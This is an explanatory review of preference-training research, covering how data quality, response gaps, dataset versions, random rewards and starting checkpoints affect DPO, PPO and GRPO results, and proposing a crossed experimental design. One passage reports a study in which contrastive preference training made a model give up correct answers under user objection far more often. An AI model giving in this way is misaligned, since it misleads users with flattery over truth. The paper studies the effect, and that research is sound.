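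The two figures usually quoted from this paper, gains of up to 8% from better data and up to 2.5% from PPO, have different baselines and cover different skills. The 8% is the gain over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness with the best datasets, so it includes everything that preference training adds. The 2.5% is PPO's gain over DPO in mathematics. Averaged over all six skills, DPO with the best dataset added 4.2 points to the SFT model, and PPO added another 1.2 with the same dataset. Data still matters more, but how much more depends on which datasets a developer is choosing between. Moving from HH-RLHF to Nectar improves DPO's average by only 0.6 points.

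Better reward models made little difference to the policy's average score. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone produced the best policy, with an average of 62.8, mainly because accuracy on GSM8K's word problems rose from 53% to 58%.

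### How far apart the two responses are

Preference pairs written by stronger models do not necessarily produce better results. When Ivison and colleagues trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with responses from only the strong, middling or weak models, the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy learns from the difference in quality (the delta) between the two responses in a pair, even when it could already write something better than both. In their simplest demonstration, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. DPO taught the model to add headings rather than to match the number in the preferred answers.

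The same idea worked for general post-training. Tülu 3's preference data came from strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, without a judge. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, DPO raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4 with their pairs and to 63.0 with the original pairs.

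They repeated this with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before training. They suspect that both responses in each pair were much better than the policy's own, so training made good behaviour less likely.

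Preference data can affect how two algorithms compare. On a version of UltraFeedback without responses from stronger models, DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. In the Qwen experiments, SFT helped when the responses came from models stronger than the policy. A paper that tested only data without such responses would exaggerate DPO's advantage over SFT.

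A small gap also makes the label less reliable. If the judge's error in comparing two responses has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the judge picks the wrong response 42% of the time when the true gap is 0.1 points and about 2% of the time when it is 1 point. Filtering out near-ties therefore both widens the average gap and removes wrong labels, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

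Correcting labels without changing the responses gives cleaner evidence of the labels' effect. The rule that the larger model's response is better matched GPT-4o's labels in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's raised truthfulness from 57.7 to 62.4 but slightly lowered the overall average, to 62.9, so the noise in the rule's labels did little harm overall. Reversing every label did more harm in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, which started with an average of 63.9. Training it to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average to 64.3, while training it with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

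*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, shows what happens when the contrast disappears. The developers ran DPO from one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint with several sets of pairs:

| Preference pairs | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Pairs from the earlier OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer writers and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 |
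| + responses from weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| + lowest-scoring response as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both of the last two kinds | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Using better writers and a better judge did not raise the average score. The developers think the writers had all become so good that the chosen and rejected responses differed little in quality. Making the rejected responses worse raised the average by 2 points. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised it 2.8 points above the result from the better kind alone, though about two thirds of that gain came from a single reasoning benchmark.

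The number of preference pairs and the choice of prompts also affect measured results. AlpacaEval scores stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising. Adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding. Ivison and colleagues found that mixing extra mathematics and coding prompts into PPO training barely changed Tülu 2's average score (62.8 to 62.4) but lowered that of a model built on Llama 3 8B from 65.8 to 58.9. The larger drop may have been one bad run, but it is still a reason not to assume that a prompt mixture tuned on one model suits another.

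### What else a pair of models teaches

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can learn to tell the writers apart instead of learning what makes a response good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this. Let p_c be the share of chosen responses with some feature and p_r the share of rejected ones. A rule that looks only at that feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

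½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model writes the preferred responses and uses bold text in 80% of them, while the smaller model writes the rejected responses and uses it in 30%, bold text alone predicts the right label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this pattern, but adding responses from other models does, because a model that often uses bold text then writes some of the rejected responses.

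When OLMo 2 1B was trained on one set of prompts, answer pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge raised its average score by 4.8 points. Pairs from just two models, with no judge, lowered it by 0.1 points on average. For one pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated the chosen answers to GSM8K problems from the rejected ones. Using nine models without a judge helped three of the four policies tested, but the gains were well below those from judged pairs.

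This result conflicts with those of Geng and colleagues and Olmo 3, where pairs from two models did at least as well as judged pairs. The experiments used different starting models, writers and benchmarks, and nobody has established which difference explains the conflict. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting cues and retrain, so their explanation for the poor results is plausible but unproven.

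When one model writes the preferred responses and another writes the rejected ones, training on the pairs can teach a behaviour that no individual pair shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then had the user object. The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time. DPO on pairs with Qwen3 32B responses as preferred and Qwen3 0.6B responses as rejected raised the rate to 35%, while DPO on the same responses with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Hardly any of the training conversations contained a user correcting the model, and none showed the model giving in.

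Six other preference losses, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, produced at least as much of this behaviour as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses increased it less than half as much. Among the losses that learn from both good and bad responses, the choice of writers therefore mattered far more than the choice of loss.

### One dataset name, several datasets

Many comparisons use UltraFeedback, but the name can refer to different sets of preference pairs. Its prompts come from several older collections, and 17 models, from GPT-4 down to Falcon 40B, generated the responses. GPT-4 then scored each response overall and on individual qualities. Developers have to turn those scores into pairs.

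Ivison and colleagues compared two ways of choosing preference pairs for DPO. DPO averaged 60.3 when they chose pairs by each response's overall score and 61.0 when they used the mean of its separate scores. The prompts, responses and algorithm were the same, yet this 0.7-point difference is as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

The original collection also includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark researchers use to test the trained models. The main experiments used a cleaned release without these prompts. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone did not raise truthfulness, so the leak may be harmless in practice. But if a paper doesn't name the release it used, readers can't tell whether the training data included TruthfulQA prompts.

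Regenerating the responses can have a much larger effect. When Olmo 3's developers rebuilt the UltraFeedback procedure with newer writers and a newer judge, DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.2 to 47.5. If a researcher trained with a new loss on the rebuilt pairs and compared the result with DPO's published score on the old ones, a loss exactly as good as DPO would seem 12 points better on AlpacaEval 2, but no better on the nine-test average. If the researcher's own policy wrote the new responses, the new loss's apparent gain would also include the benefit of fresher data.

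A larger helper model can inflate a result in the same way. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) reports that a variant of DPO with a 10-billion-parameter reference model raised a half-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 13.4% to 22.5%. With a reference model the same size as the trained model, the variant reached only 14.5%. An existing distillation method that used the larger model reached 20.3%.

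### Random rewards and the starting model

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the measured effect of a reward can depend heavily on the starting model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

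Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to GRPO's clipping, which never stops a very likely token from gaining probability but does block large decreases. Random updates in both directions therefore make likely tokens slightly more likely. In Qwen, this strengthened an existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which suits these problems.

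Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that this and several similar papers had understated how well the models performed before training. A summary by researchers at the chip company Graphcore, *Spurious Rewards*, puts the starting accuracy at 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. From that baseline, random rewards would have added 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. The original team also found that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points (*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*), which suggests that much of the apparent learning was a change in how the model responded to the test's format.

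Another possible explanation is contamination, where the model saw the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and again found none on Llama. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards cause the model to retrieve stored answers.

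Contamination may not explain all of the gains, since later experiments also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's listed data, though this doesn't show whether the test problems were. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the starting model more strictly. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens, on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so response quality could not have been the only cause.

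Ordinary differences between starting checkpoints also affect results after training. Olmo 3's conversational model scored 3.3 points higher after SFT when its developers started from their reasoning model. In single runs, the same reinforcement learning stage reached a score of 74.1 when it started from a DPO checkpoint and 71.9 when it started from the SFT checkpoint.

### A crossed design

Most of these experiments vary one cause, or two at most. The crossed design used for reward models can be extended by running every algorithm with every dataset from every starting model. Here is a small example with invented scores:

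| Starting model | Old pairs, DPO | Old pairs, new loss | New pairs, DPO | New pairs, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 51 | 56 | 57 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 61 | 64 |

A paper that compares the new loss on new pairs with DPO on old pairs would report a gain of 7 points with model A, but DPO also gains 6 points when it is trained on the new pairs. If the paper also switched to model B for the new loss, it would report a gain of 14 points. Averaged over the whole table, the new loss adds 1.25 points, the new pairs add 4.25 and the better starting model adds 7.75. These averages don't show that, with model B, the new loss adds nothing on the old pairs and 3 points on the new ones.

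Such a table can mislead unless the comparisons are controlled. PPO's reward model must be trained on the same pairs as DPO, as in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues. To compare response writers or labels, the datasets need the same prompts and the same number of pairs. If each starting model writes its own responses, the pairs will differ between models, so the researcher should use the same procedure for every model and also test them all with one fixed set of pairs. Every combination needs its own tuning and runs with several seeds.

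Two controls would detect the problems that *Spurious Rewards* exposed. The first is to train each starting model with random rewards, or with shuffled preference labels for DPO. Any gain from this training comes from something other than human preferences. The second is to use a test newer than all the starting models and prompt each model in the format that gives its best score before training.

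Compute is the main obstacle to testing every combination of algorithm, dataset and starting model. A PPO run with a 13-billion-parameter policy took Ivison and colleagues three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, and a DPO run took nine hours. Two algorithms, three datasets, three starting models and three seeds make 54 runs. The 27 PPO runs alone would take 81 days on that hardware, before any tuning. Smaller models would make the full design practical, but the algorithms might rank differently at larger sizes. If there is compute for only one extra run, the most useful one would train the old algorithm on the new data from the new starting model, because that result is most often missing.
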